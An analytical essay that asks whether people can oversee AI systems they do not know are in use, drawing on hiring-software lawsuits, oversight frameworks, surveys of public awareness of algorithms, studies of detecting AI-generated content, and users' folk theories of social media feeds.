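# Can People Oversee AI They Do Not Know Is There?

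## What oversight asks of an ordinary user

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person watches what an AI system does and steps in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while those systems are in use. Lawmakers mostly have staff in mind, such as a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a scan or an operator ready to press the stop button. Many more people read text that AI wrote, scroll through posts that it chose or live with decisions that it shaped, often without being told that it played a part. AI can go undisclosed without any intent to deceive, for example when an employer doesn't think to mention the software.

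Someone applies for a job through a company's website and hears nothing for six weeks. Perhaps a recruiter read the application and preferred others, or perhaps a program scored the résumé against the job posting and ranked it so low that no recruiter reached it. The applicant cannot tell which happened. The White House's *Notice and Explanation*, part of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, uses almost this example to explain why people need to know when an automated system is in use. An applicant who knew about the ranking could at least ask what went into it, or ask for a person to look again. Without that knowledge, the applicant can still polish the résumé and try elsewhere, but has no idea what needed fixing.

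Even applicants who have gone to court struggle to find out whether AI screened them. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Workday, which supplies hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations, must face claims that its AI tools weeded out applicants at other companies. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, and each must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them to belong. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It added that the applicants' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that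 had not.

That is one side's argument, and the judge will not hear it until March 2027. The comparison is also crude, because rejection rates could differ a good deal between those two groups of employers without any single applicant being able to see it. But it seems about right as an account of what one person can learn from one rejection.

### What can be hidden

People can be unaware of AI in at least four ways. Some do not know that a system exists. This is true of the job applicant, and of the parent in another of the White House's examples, whom a child welfare agency investigates because of an algorithmic risk score without ever having disclosed that it was collecting data for one. Others see or hear a system's output but do not know that AI produced it, as when someone reads a restaurant review or talks to a voice on a helpline and mistakes the machine for a person.

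People may also not notice AI when it is part of a human's work. A defendant whom a judge refuses bail knows who made the decision, but may not know that a program had already labelled them "high risk". People can also know that a system is there and be wrong about its purpose. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) described office badges that opened doors for their wearers and let the telephone system forward calls to whatever room they were in. Weiser warned that bosses, government officials and marketing firms could make "unpleasant use" of the same location data.

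People in these situations have different means of oversight. The reader of a machine-written review can judge the review itself and may find it unconvincing. The defendant has a judge and a lawyer who can ask questions. The badge wearer knows which device to take off, but may not realize there is a reason to. The applicant has none of these options, so a system that nobody knows about is the hardest to oversee.

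### Four conditions, written for people with the job

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it, and they know about the risk and the action, are able to carry the action out, and want to. The paper treats these four conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so the applicant would have to meet all of them to count as an overseer.

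Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The amount needed depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone overseeing a tool that rates university applications may only need to be able to override a rating and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or actions that everyone in the workplace ignores by default.

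Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. It does not require perfect knowledge. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through. A severely sleep-deprived person cannot do this, nor can someone whose mind drifts from the boredom of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour has the necessary power and knowledge but is useless as a safeguard.

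On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. So a person who did not know about a system is not responsible for failing to catch its mistakes, and it would be strange for a company to list that person among its safeguards.

Sterz and colleagues, like nearly everyone else in this field, wrote with appointed overseers in mind. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, describe the typical overseer as an expert in the task or someone trained to spot AI failures. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are stricter. They write that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to designate people for it and train them. Read literally, that rules out every ordinary user, however well informed. The first draft of the AI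 Act even used "user" to mean the organisation that deploys a system, and the European Parliament replaced the word with "deployer" to prevent confusion with the end user.

There are still reasons to extend the idea of oversight to ordinary users. Sterz and colleagues say their definition of effectiveness is broad enough to cover many roles besides that of an appointed overseer. Companies already leave part of the checking to their customers. Chatbot providers tell people to verify important answers, and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, ask for approval as they go. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore describes the line between user and overseer as blurred. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) treats oversight as a human capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene, which formal checkpoints express only in part. In this broader sense, user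 oversight is an ordinary person's ability to notice, judge, correct, refuse or contest what an AI system does to them.

The four conditions apply to ordinary users to different degrees. Intentions may carry over best, since a job applicant cares far more about what happens to her application than a bored employee in a control room would. But her concern is for her own application, so if the ranking wrongly favours her, she has no reason to report it, and the people below her on the list get no help. Self-control carries over in that most adults can decide and act, though a user has no time set aside for watching software and usually has something else to do.

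Ordinary users often have little causal power. A user may be able to accept, decline or leave, and some of those choices change nothing. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch ten short videos of a delivery drone in flight. Each time the drone got into trouble, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the last round, every action ended in a crash. People who had been given one option throughout felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and also felt that they knew less and had less to do with causing it. Among the other groups, the number of options made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Everyone could also reject all the actions on offer, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

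The experiment measured participants' feelings in a simulation with nothing at stake, so it cannot establish who was actually responsible. It does suggest that people recognise when they have no real choice. Yet participants given a single option also made the best decisions, because the AI had removed every wrong answer, so the outcome can be good even when the person does almost nothing. All 274 participants also knew that they were overseeing a machine, which gave them the beginnings of epistemic access, the condition that undisclosed AI removes.

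### The argument and its weak point

The central argument about unaware users is short:

1. To oversee an AI system, a person needs epistemic access to it: enough knowledge of what it does, what could go wrong and what they could do about it.
2. Nobody has epistemic access to a system without knowing that it exists.
3. So a person who does not know that a system exists cannot oversee it.

The White House document makes the same claim, calling clear notice "a prerequisite for achieving the other protections" in its framework. If so, awareness is necessary, but how much it would help remains an open question.

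It also leaves a gap for people who only suspect that AI is being used. Erin Kistler has applied for hundreds of jobs and suspects that "an unseen force" keeps her applications from getting a fair look (HR Brew, 2026). She is one of two named plaintiffs suing Eightfold, a hiring software company. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that hidden AI collected often inaccurate information about "unsuspecting job applicants" and scored them from 0 to 5 for employers. Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026). A suspicion like Kistler's falls well short of knowledge, because she cannot tell from it which of several hundred employers used which tools. But it gives a person a reason to start asking, which an unaware applicant lacks.

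The second premise has a more serious problem. People often reject bad results without knowing what produced them. A patient who reads in her file that she is allergic to penicillin, and knows that she is not, can have the error corrected whether a nurse or a transcription program made it. Sterz and colleagues' own account supports this objection, since they hold that people have enough epistemic access if they know enough to achieve their relevant objectives. The patient meets that standard if her objective is a correct file.

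One of the White House's real cases supports the same conclusion. A lawyer represented an older client with disabilities who had lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The decision went against past practice, and the lawyer could not work out the reason for it until a witness at a court hearing mentioned that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to decide who was eligible. The case was already in court by then, so not knowing about the algorithm had not prevented the challenge. The White House text says only that the lack of a timely explanation made the decision "harder" to understand and contest, not impossible.

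### Correcting an output and overseeing a system

The objection is right about correction, but whether it also applies to oversight depends on how the two differ. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes an intervention that changes one decision from one that changes the process behind all such decisions. It also distinguishes a person who is merely in a position to override an output from a human overseer, who must be "systematically prepared" to "consciously monitor operations" and to intervene so as to reduce the risks that the AI creates. The patient with the wrong allergy is in a position to override, but she is not monitoring the operations of a transcription program because she doesn't know there is one.

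In practice, her correction fixes only her own file. If the program makes the same mistake with every patient who mentions penicillin, it will keep doing so. The overseer of the university admissions tool overrides the bad rating and then reports the fault to the provider. Someone who doesn't know a system is involved can still correct an error, but has no reason to think of reporting it to a provider. People also have to see an error before they can object to it. When a system's output is an omission, such as an application that no recruiter ever opened, the person affected receives nothing to inspect or send back.

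Baum and Laux point out that an overseer who watches a system and chooses not to intervene is still useful, because she certifies the output by letting it through when she would have stopped a bad one. Users who don't know the system is there make no such judgment when they stay silent. A company that treats a lack of complaints as approval of its undisclosed AI is counting people who never had the chance to complain about it.

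So the conclusion holds if "oversee" means watching over a system, but not if it means only getting rid of a bad result. Many people want only the latter, and that is enough when the problem is confined to their own case. Someone else can also use corrections from people unaware of the AI to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model. The patients need not know that the model exists, but the officer must know about it and read the reports.

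### The case for technology that nobody notices

People don't need to notice every system that serves them. "The most profound technologies are those that disappear," Weiser wrote at the start of his essay, which set out the idea of ubiquitous computing, with hundreds of small computers in every room, as unremarkable as the wires in the walls. His models were writing, which covers street signs and sweet wrappers and which literate people read without effort, and the electric motor. He counted 22 motors and 25 solenoids in the shop manual of a typical car, and remarked that an attentive driver might manage to notice each one starting, "but there would be no point to it". Weiser attributed the disappearance to human psychology. Once people have learned something well enough, they stop being aware of it and can think about other things.

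A spam filter fits the description well. It makes many small decisions for a person, most of them right, and a notice about each one would be more disruptive than the spam itself. Anyone who thinks all AI involvement calls for the user's attention has to explain what that attention would achieve here.

The comparison helps the job applicant less than it might seem to. *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, a later essay by Weiser and Brown, argued that good background technology moves easily between the edge of attention and its centre, and that people take control of a thing by bringing it back to the centre. A driver ignores the engine until it makes an odd noise, then listens. For that to work, trouble has to be noticeable and the person has to know where to look. The car's motors are all listed in a manual that anyone can consult. The spam filter meets both conditions fairly well, because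 junk that it misses turns up in the inbox and a genuine message that it wrongly catches usually sits in a folder the user can open. Somebody who has never heard of the folder doesn't get the message, and is then in much the same position as the applicant.

Engineers look after motors and spam filters. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight, in which one person corrects single outputs as they appear while others study the system's behaviour over weeks or enforce the rules that apply to it. A system can therefore be under good oversight even when its users do not know it is there, but their protection then depends entirely on other people doing that work.

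Weiser warned that his own proposal, which put hundreds of networked sensors in every room, could make earlier totalitarianism look like "sheerest anarchy", and that a single rogue device could record everything around it. He liked a remedy from Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted computers to have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world. A burglar can break through a locked door but leaves evidence, and an intruder in a computer system should be unable to avoid leaving evidence too. Under such a rule, people could ignore the machines around them most of the time and still find a trace when they had reason to look, but a two-line rejection email contains no such trace.

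## How often people notice that AI is involved

The rejected applicant has almost no evidence that AI was involved. Most people also encounter AI in places where they could notice it, such as a news feed that leaves things out or a helpline voice that pauses oddly. It is hard to measure how many do notice, because asking people about AI alerts them that it may be there.

Interviewers try to avoid this by asking about something ordinary. For MediaShift's *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017), a researcher asked students how the sites where they found news chose what to show them, without using the words "personalization" or "algorithms", to avoid planting the idea. Such interviews can reveal false beliefs as well as gaps in knowledge, but they are slow, so the samples are small. They also rely on people knowing what influenced them. In *The Ranking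 Effect* (2025), participants chose posts from r/popular, a Reddit feed. A post's position strongly affected whether they picked it, yet they rarely gave position as a reason.

In a survey, researchers can ask thousands of people whether they have used AI this week, for example, but the answers depend on what each person counts as AI. A recognition quiz, in which people pick the AI-based item from a list, has right answers. But people taking it know that one of the items uses AI, a hint they seldom get in daily life. In a blind test, people judge whether a human or a machine made each text, picture or voice, and researchers compare their answers with the known sources. This measures how well people can spot AI when told to look for it.

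### The Facebook feed in 2015

The best-known interviews on the subject are more than ten years old, and Facebook has changed a lot since. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015), recruited 40 people around Champaign, Illinois, who roughly matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. All but one used Facebook at least once a day. The researchers asked each of them to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a post with all her friends, and then asked whether it would appear in their own feed.

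Twenty-five of the 40 people (62.5%) assumed that their Facebook feed was unfiltered. They thought that if they missed a post, it was because they had scrolled too fast or not logged in often enough. The other 15 knew that Facebook filtered the feed.

The researchers then showed everyone what the filter had done, using a tool they had built called FeedVis. One column listed up to a week of posts by all of a participant's friends. A second column listed only the posts that had reached the participant's feed, leaving gaps where posts had been hidden. Another screen sorted friends by how much of what they posted got through. Fifteen of the people who had not known about the filter were very surprised by the length of the full list, and one compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*.

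Eleven of them also realized they had misjudged a friend. Seven had assumed that some friends never posted. One thought a friend had closed her account because of family problems. Others had taken the silence personally. One of these, quoted in the paper's title, had never seen a particular friend post anything and had concluded that the two of them were not close.

A patient can spot a wrong allergy in her file without knowing that a program wrote it, because she knows her own allergies. These Facebook users had no such knowledge to check against. A filtered feed looked complete to them, and when a friend did seem to have gone quiet, there was a perfectly good human explanation to hand. (People's informal theories about hidden systems are the subject of the next section.)

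Having something to compare helped people notice the filter. Twelve of the 15 aware participants had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others. Seven had reasoned that with so many posts there had to be a filter. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group were also aware, since Facebook gave them statistics on how many people each post had reached. Aware participants opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with about seven for the others. Neither years on Facebook nor number of friends made a noticeable difference. People can seemingly look at a system's output for years without suspecting that the system exists. The comparison is rough with 40 participants, and some of the influence could run the other way, because people who know about a filter have more reason to experiment with the settings.

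Anger was a common first reaction, but it often faded. When Eslami and colleagues let participants rearrange the results, the participants moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility but only 17% of the individual posts. By the end, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter. Many of the hidden posts were about friends' interactions with each other, such as likes, comments and birthday messages, and had little to do with the participants.

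Two to six months later the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 people replied. Twenty-one said they had started to manipulate what they saw, mostly by switching to the "Most Recent" setting or by being more careful about what they liked. Three used Facebook less, and one person gave it up because she felt it had lied to her. Satisfaction with the feed was the same or higher for 24 of the 30 and lower for six. The paper reports that 83% changed their behaviour, but it also mentions nine people who reported no change, which would make it 70%. The results are self-reported, there was no control group, and a quarter of the participants never answered. Still, 13 people began using the settings, which had always been available, only after they learned that there was something to adjust.

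Another study from the same year seems to contradict this one. Rader and Gray asked Facebook users whether they believed their feed showed them every post their friends created, and let them answer in their own words. The marketing agency IntoTheMinds summarizes both studies in *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm* and reports that 73% felt some stories were hidden. On a quick reading, about three-quarters of users were aware, compared with 37.5% in the Illinois study.

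But the two questions measure different things. A person can believe that she isn't getting every post because her friends restrict who sees them, or because she is rarely online, without suspecting a filter. Only 20% of Rader and Gray's users suggested that an algorithm might be responsible. Eslami and colleagues counted people as aware only if they attributed missing posts to filtering, and their figure falls between the other two. The wording of each question also influences the answer. "Does your feed show you every post?" tends to prompt a no, while a story about a friend who shares something with all her friends makes yes seem natural. It would be a mistake to treat any one of these numbers as the true rate of awareness in 2015. Many users had some sense that posts were missing, but far fewer knew that filtering was the reason.

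Other findings from those years also vary widely. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) cites a sample in which fewer than a quarter of regular Facebook users knew about the filtering, yet its own participants were comparatively well aware that YouTube recommends videos by algorithm. Perhaps it is easier to tell that a list of suggested videos has been selected than that a feed leaves posts out. In 2018, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked American adults on Facebook a harder question, whether they understood why certain posts appeared in their feed, and 53% said they did not. Only 14% thought ordinary users had a lot of control over their feed.

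### What counts as using AI

Newer surveys ask about AI in general, which raises the problem of how to define it. The most quoted result comes from the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (Maese, January 2025) reported that nearly all Americans use products with AI features and that 64% don't realise it. The survey itself is solid, with 3,975 adults from a panel that Gallup recruits at random and a margin of error of at most 2.6 percentage points (Gallup, 2025).

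Gallup inferred the 64% figure from two sets of answers rather than asking people directly whether they knew they were using AI. It first asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. Thirty-six per cent said yes, 50% said no and 14% were not sure. It then asked about six kinds of product: virtual assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. Ninety-nine per cent had used at least one that week, and 83% had used at least four. Gallup counted everyone who answered "no" or "not sure" to the first question as unaware, which gives 64%.

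This works only if all six kinds of product count as AI. Gallup defined AI as computer systems "able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Weather forecasts were the most widely used product on its list, at 87%, and computers have been producing them for decades. Someone who checked the forecast, shopped online and said she had not used AI that week is not clearly wrong.

A stricter count from Gallup's breakdown includes only virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, the clearest case of AI on the list. Half of all adults had used one that week, including 35% of those who said they had not used AI and 47% of those who were unsure. In total, about 24% of American adults had used a virtual assistant but did not say that they had used AI. This is well below 64%, but it is still about half of the people who had used an assistant.

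Even the smaller figure, from Gallup, mixes two groups, so it does not show that a quarter of Americans failed to notice a machine. The first group knows that a machine is involved but doesn't call it artificial intelligence. A person who asks Alexa for a recipe can ignore it, correct it or unplug it, whatever she calls it. The second group doesn't know that a machine is involved, like someone who believes that her feed shows everything her friends post and doesn't realize that anything is being selected. Only this group lacks the epistemic access that oversight requires.

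A quiz avoids some of the trouble with definitions, since people choose between given answers. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports how 11,004 US adults answered six questions in December 2022. Each question had four options and a "not sure". In one, the right answer was a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep, and the wrong ones were a thermometer, a home Covid test and a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Sixty-eight per cent got it right. Fewer people correctly answered the questions about customer service chatbots (65%), product recommendations (64%), cameras that recognise faces (62%), music playlists (57%) and spam filters (51%). Thirty per cent got all six right and 31% got two or fewer.

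These scores probably overstate how much people notice. People who guessed at random would get a quarter of the answers right on average, and it is easy to see that a thermometer is less likely to use AI than a device that interprets sleep. Picking a spam filter from a list is also much easier than thinking of one when an expected email doesn't arrive.

By 2026 nearly everyone in the United States had heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 adults that February. Forty-eight per cent said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, although the wording of the question changed slightly. The share who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% to 36%. When asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots, by far the most common answer, while 8% named robots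 and science fiction and 3% named search engines. Neither social media feeds nor automated decisions had their own category among the answers given by at least 3% of people.

So the increase may be mostly in awareness of chatbots, which people open on purpose and rarely mistake for anything else. People may also have become better at spotting AI elsewhere, but Pew did not repeat its six-question quiz. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot could easily use it every day and never wonder whether AI ranked her job application.

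### Who knows, and about which systems

Norway has some of the best data on who is aware of algorithms, partly because researchers there asked the same question twice. For *Kjennskap til algoritmer*, Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021) surveyed 1,558 people in 2016 and 1,624 in 2018, weighting both samples to match the population. They asked how familiar people were with the use of algorithms to present recommendations, advertisements and content online, and gave examples such as Spotify and YouTube. The share with no awareness fell from 58.2% to 40.6%. The researchers could not explain such a large drop from their data, but they suspect that new European privacy rules and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, both in the news in spring 2018, contributed to it.

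| No awareness of algorithms, Norway | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 53.0% | 33.5% |
| Women | 63.5% | 47.9% |
| Aged 15–29 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Aged 30–49 | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Aged 50 and over | 77.5% | 59.7% |
| School education only | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| Long university education | 35.7% | 23.9% |

People aged 30 to 49 caught up with the youngest group in two years. The over-50s also improved, but in 2018 most still reported no awareness. *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (Grant, 2021) notes that 98% of Norwegians have internet access, so a lack of access can't explain much of this.

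Gran and colleagues acknowledge that, because their question uses the word "algorithm", people who know from experience that Spotify learns their taste may still say no. Others may claim to know more than they do. The researchers assume that such exaggeration stays fairly constant over time but allow that it may differ between men and women, which would affect the gap between them.

In Pew's quiz, 38% of men and 23% of women got all six answers right, but women chose "not sure" more often on every question, and those who do so give up the chance of a lucky guess. I would therefore be wary of reading much into the difference between the sexes. The differences by education and income look too large to be explained by guessing. Fifty-three per cent of people with a postgraduate degree got all six right, against 14% of those with a high school diploma or less, and the figures for upper and lower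 incomes were 52% and 15%. Eder and Sehl's *Being aware of algorithmic personalization?* surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom about personalised news in January 2021, and also found that awareness varied with age, gender and interest in politics.

Whether people know that AI is involved depends at least as much on what the system is used for as on who is asked. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) presents a survey of 3,513 UK residents, run with the Alan Turing Institute, in which 93% had heard of driverless cars. National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would 'boost comfort' with AI* reported that 90% of the same respondents knew about facial recognition in policing, but only 18% knew that AI is used to help assess people for welfare benefits. In the previous round, from 2022, awareness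 of AI in welfare decisions was 19%, according to Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support 'laws and regulations'*. The figure hardly changed between the two surveys, even though ChatGPT came out and public discussion of AI grew in that time.

That worries me more than the Gallup headline. Nearly all British people have heard of driverless cars, though few have ridden in one. A benefits assessment can decide whether someone pays the rent, and the people assessed tend to have low incomes, as did those who scored badly on Pew's quiz in the United States. Someone who has heard that AI is used in welfare may also not know that it was used on their own claim, and none of these surveys measures whether people know this. To measure it, researchers would have to know more about each case than the claimant does, as Eslami and colleagues did when they retrieved hidden posts from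 Facebook. In hiring, even a lawsuit against Workday has yet to establish which applicants its tools ranked.

### Telling machine-made from human-made

When researchers test people on texts, pictures and voices, they at least know which items AI made. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 experiments, published in 2025 and early 2026, in which people had to say whether AI or a human had produced something. Most of the results were not much better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing when half the items are AI-made. The table shows a selection of the results.

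| Material | Judges | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Voices in Korean | 36 native speakers | 75.4% |
| Stories in Hungarian | 576 readers | 66% |
| Photorealistic images (AI-made ones only) | 104 adults | 63.7% |
| Phishing-related content | 21 security professionals | 57% |
| Medical school personal statements | 17 admissions readers | 56% |
| Restaurant reviews | 151 online consumers | 53.2% |
| Student essays | 60 trainee teachers | 49.9% |
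| Translations into Arabic (machine-made ones only) | 20 university instructors | 28% |

The 28% covers only the machine translations, and people who lean towards answering "human" will always do badly on those, so it does not necessarily mean that the instructors did worse than chance. The average for images combines very different results for different generators. People recognised only 29% of the pictures made with one of them, FLUX.1-dev, as AI.

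Ramos did not calculate an overall average, because the experiments were too different from one another. Some experiments produced more than one result, for a total of 34. Eight were reliably above chance and one was reliably below it. People did best with voices, where all three results beat chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. These counts slightly understate people's ability, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges instead of the number of judgments, and several experiments had fewer than ten judges. By that method, a score of 50% from eight people has a margin of error stretching from about 22% to 78%, so a group that small could hardly have scored reliably above chance unless nearly everyone was right.

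Larger samples give similar results, however. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to recognise AI-written self-presentations and were right 50 to 52% of the time. It also notes that training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, an older model, only to about 55%. Poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

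*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who rated each text on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. The ratings for AI-written and human-written news were practically the same. This fits with the other results, but I wouldn't rely much on this study. About 98% of the texts came from AI, which would leave fewer than 50 judgments of human writing if people saw the texts in the same proportions. The reported counts are also inconsistent, because the paper gives a minimum of five texts per participant, and 1,054 people would then have made more than 5,000 judgments. In addition, all six AI models date from 2024 or earlier.

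Some people do far better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which people who use language models every day for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the passages that gave it away. Knowing the subject seems to help less. In Ramos's review, experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons were right about the authorship of manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time. But two people who assess applicants for a physical therapy degree caught 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements. This result comes from only two people, but it suggests that detection depends a lot on how the text was produced. Frequent use of AI does not always help either, and it made no significant difference in the test with photorealistic images.

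### Confidence, and being warned

People are poor judges of how well they can recognise AI content. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Labajová that found a pronounced gap between how well people thought they could recognise it on social media and how well they did. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites earlier work on deepfake faces in which people's confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

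*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) offers a likely reason, though it is still a hypothesis. People remember the fakes they caught but don't notice the ones that fooled them. Someone who spots a hand with six fingers learns that she can spot AI pictures, but nobody tells her about the ones she missed, so experience alone may make her more confident without making her any better. Self-assessment still has some value. Loth and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.35) between how familiar people said they were with fake news and how accurately they judged a text's source.

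A more basic difficulty is that a blind test warns its participants. They know that some of the items come from a machine, and their only task is to look for them. In an experiment by Kober and colleagues, which Ramos includes, twenty-one women chatted by text with an AI and with a human experimenter. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when the researchers had told them beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time without that warning. With so few participants, the exact figures could easily be off, but the gap is wide and in the expected direction. Even the women who got no warning eventually had to say who they thought they had been talking to, a question that callers to a helpline usually never face.

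So people may be less likely to notice AI in ordinary life than the blind tests suggest, at least in conversation. Their attention also fades as they read more, and many people see more than 30 posts a day. Participants in the news experiment improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 their accuracy fell and they increasingly called everything fake.

Readers who watch for undisclosed AI may still be wrong most of the times they suspect it. In a 2025 experiment by Fiedler and Döpke, also included in Ramos's review, 63 university lecturers judged whether academic texts were written by AI or by humans. They recognised 57% of the AI-written texts and 64% of the human ones. If a lecturer with that record read 100 essays, ten of them by AI, she would flag about six of the AI essays and about 32 that students wrote themselves. If half the essays were by AI, most of her suspicions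 would be right. How far she should trust her judgment therefore depends on how many of the essays are undisclosed AI text, which she cannot tell from reading them.

People may do better when they compare notes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* looks at r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious material together, though its title suggests that the advantage may not last. But someone has to find a picture suspicious before they post it there. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* looks at Amazon reviewers who were suspicious enough to accuse a book of being machine-written, and leaves open whether they recognised something or only guessed. The author of a wrongly accused book would find it hard to prove that the reviewer was guessing.

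## What people believe about systems they cannot see

People who suspect that a system sorts their posts or picks their advertisements see only its output and have to guess how it works. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories, and people act on them whether or not they are right. *Investigating Users’ Understanding of Invisible Algorithms and Designing around It* (Eslami and Karahalios, 2017) mentions teenagers who believed that Facebook ranked posts higher if they contained commercial keywords. The teenagers added product names to their own posts and had no way of finding out whether it helped.

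People form theories about an algorithm only if they at least suspect that it exists. Facebook users who did not know about the filter formed theories about their friends instead. For someone who does suspect a system, a good theory could bring her much closer to epistemic access, but a bad one may stop her from looking further.

### How a theory forms

A student who had recently moved from India to the United States posted photos on Instagram to show friends back home what life there was like, but the photos got little attention. Then, while searching the app for news of a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, the searchable keywords that people attach to posts. The student concluded that hashtags were the main factor in who sees a post, and started using them. After that, the photos got more attention, including from the friends back home.

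This is one of 28 interviews in DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), and it shows most of the process by which people form such theories. The student looked for a cause after a disappointing result, noticed a possible one by chance, and then changed behaviour in a way that seemed to confirm it. The confirmation is weaker than it must have felt. Hashtags may well have brought in viewers, but the student could also have taken better pictures by then or gained more followers, and there is no way to rerun the month on Instagram without the hashtags. Even if the hashtags did help, they may not have been the main factor.

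People often become confident in a guess about a system after hearing it from others. Another participant had noticed at school that strangers' posts appeared on Facebook when a friend had commented on them, and guessed that likes and comments mattered. Some experimenting and several conversations with friends supported this guess. The participant became sure when a boyfriend, who had missed a particular post, explained that Facebook filters by how often you like someone's posts, which he had read on Reddit. Agreement among friends is weaker evidence when they read the same websites, because they are not independent sources.

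Eighty-nine per cent of the participants drew on what they saw on the platform itself, and half combined this with news articles or advice from people they knew. They looked at which friends kept appearing and at what happened after they liked something. They also noticed what did not happen. An exchange student from Singapore decided that Instagram ignored location, because posts by people in the United States did not rank above those from home. Another participant reasoned that Facebook must be sorting posts by content because it offered the option "don't show me content like this". If many people think this way, a company can change what users believe about how its system works just by adding a button, whatever the button does.

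DeVito and colleagues also report that participants who relied only on outside information all had below-average internet skills. The paper's percentages imply that there were only about three of them, so this is little more than an anecdote. The paper has stronger evidence about how firmly people hold their theories. Interviewers wrote each factor a participant had mentioned on a card and asked the participant to arrange the cards, in any form, to show how the platform chose posts. Most people made a ranked list or a rough flowchart. The interviewers then offered new cards with factors from earlier research. About 61% of participants readily revised their theories, while 29% defended theirs, including one who rejected every new card. People with fixed theories tended to have built them from their own observations, with little influence from anyone else, so they had missed conversations that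 might have corrected them.

All 28 were between 19 and 25 and came from in and around one American university. Older people may well go about it differently.

### Ten theories about one feed

The researchers who built FeedVis, which showed Facebook users which of their friends' posts the filter had held back, also collected users' theories about the filter. For *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), they interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them what the filter had done. They describe the display as having "seams", visible hints of automation in an interface that normally hides it. Weiser wanted people to be able to stop noticing technology, but seams draw their attention back to it.

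The interviews produced ten theories, which Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* lists with examples.

| Theory | What people believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | You see more of the friends you interact with |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | The type of post matters (one user thought plain text travelled furthest) |
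| Narcissus | You see more of people who have something in common with you |
| Original content | A photo of your own reaches more people than one you reshare |
| Control panel | Settings, and things you have hidden before, shape the feed |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly crowd out the rest |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and nobody can really know how it works |
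| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some of each friend's posts by chance |

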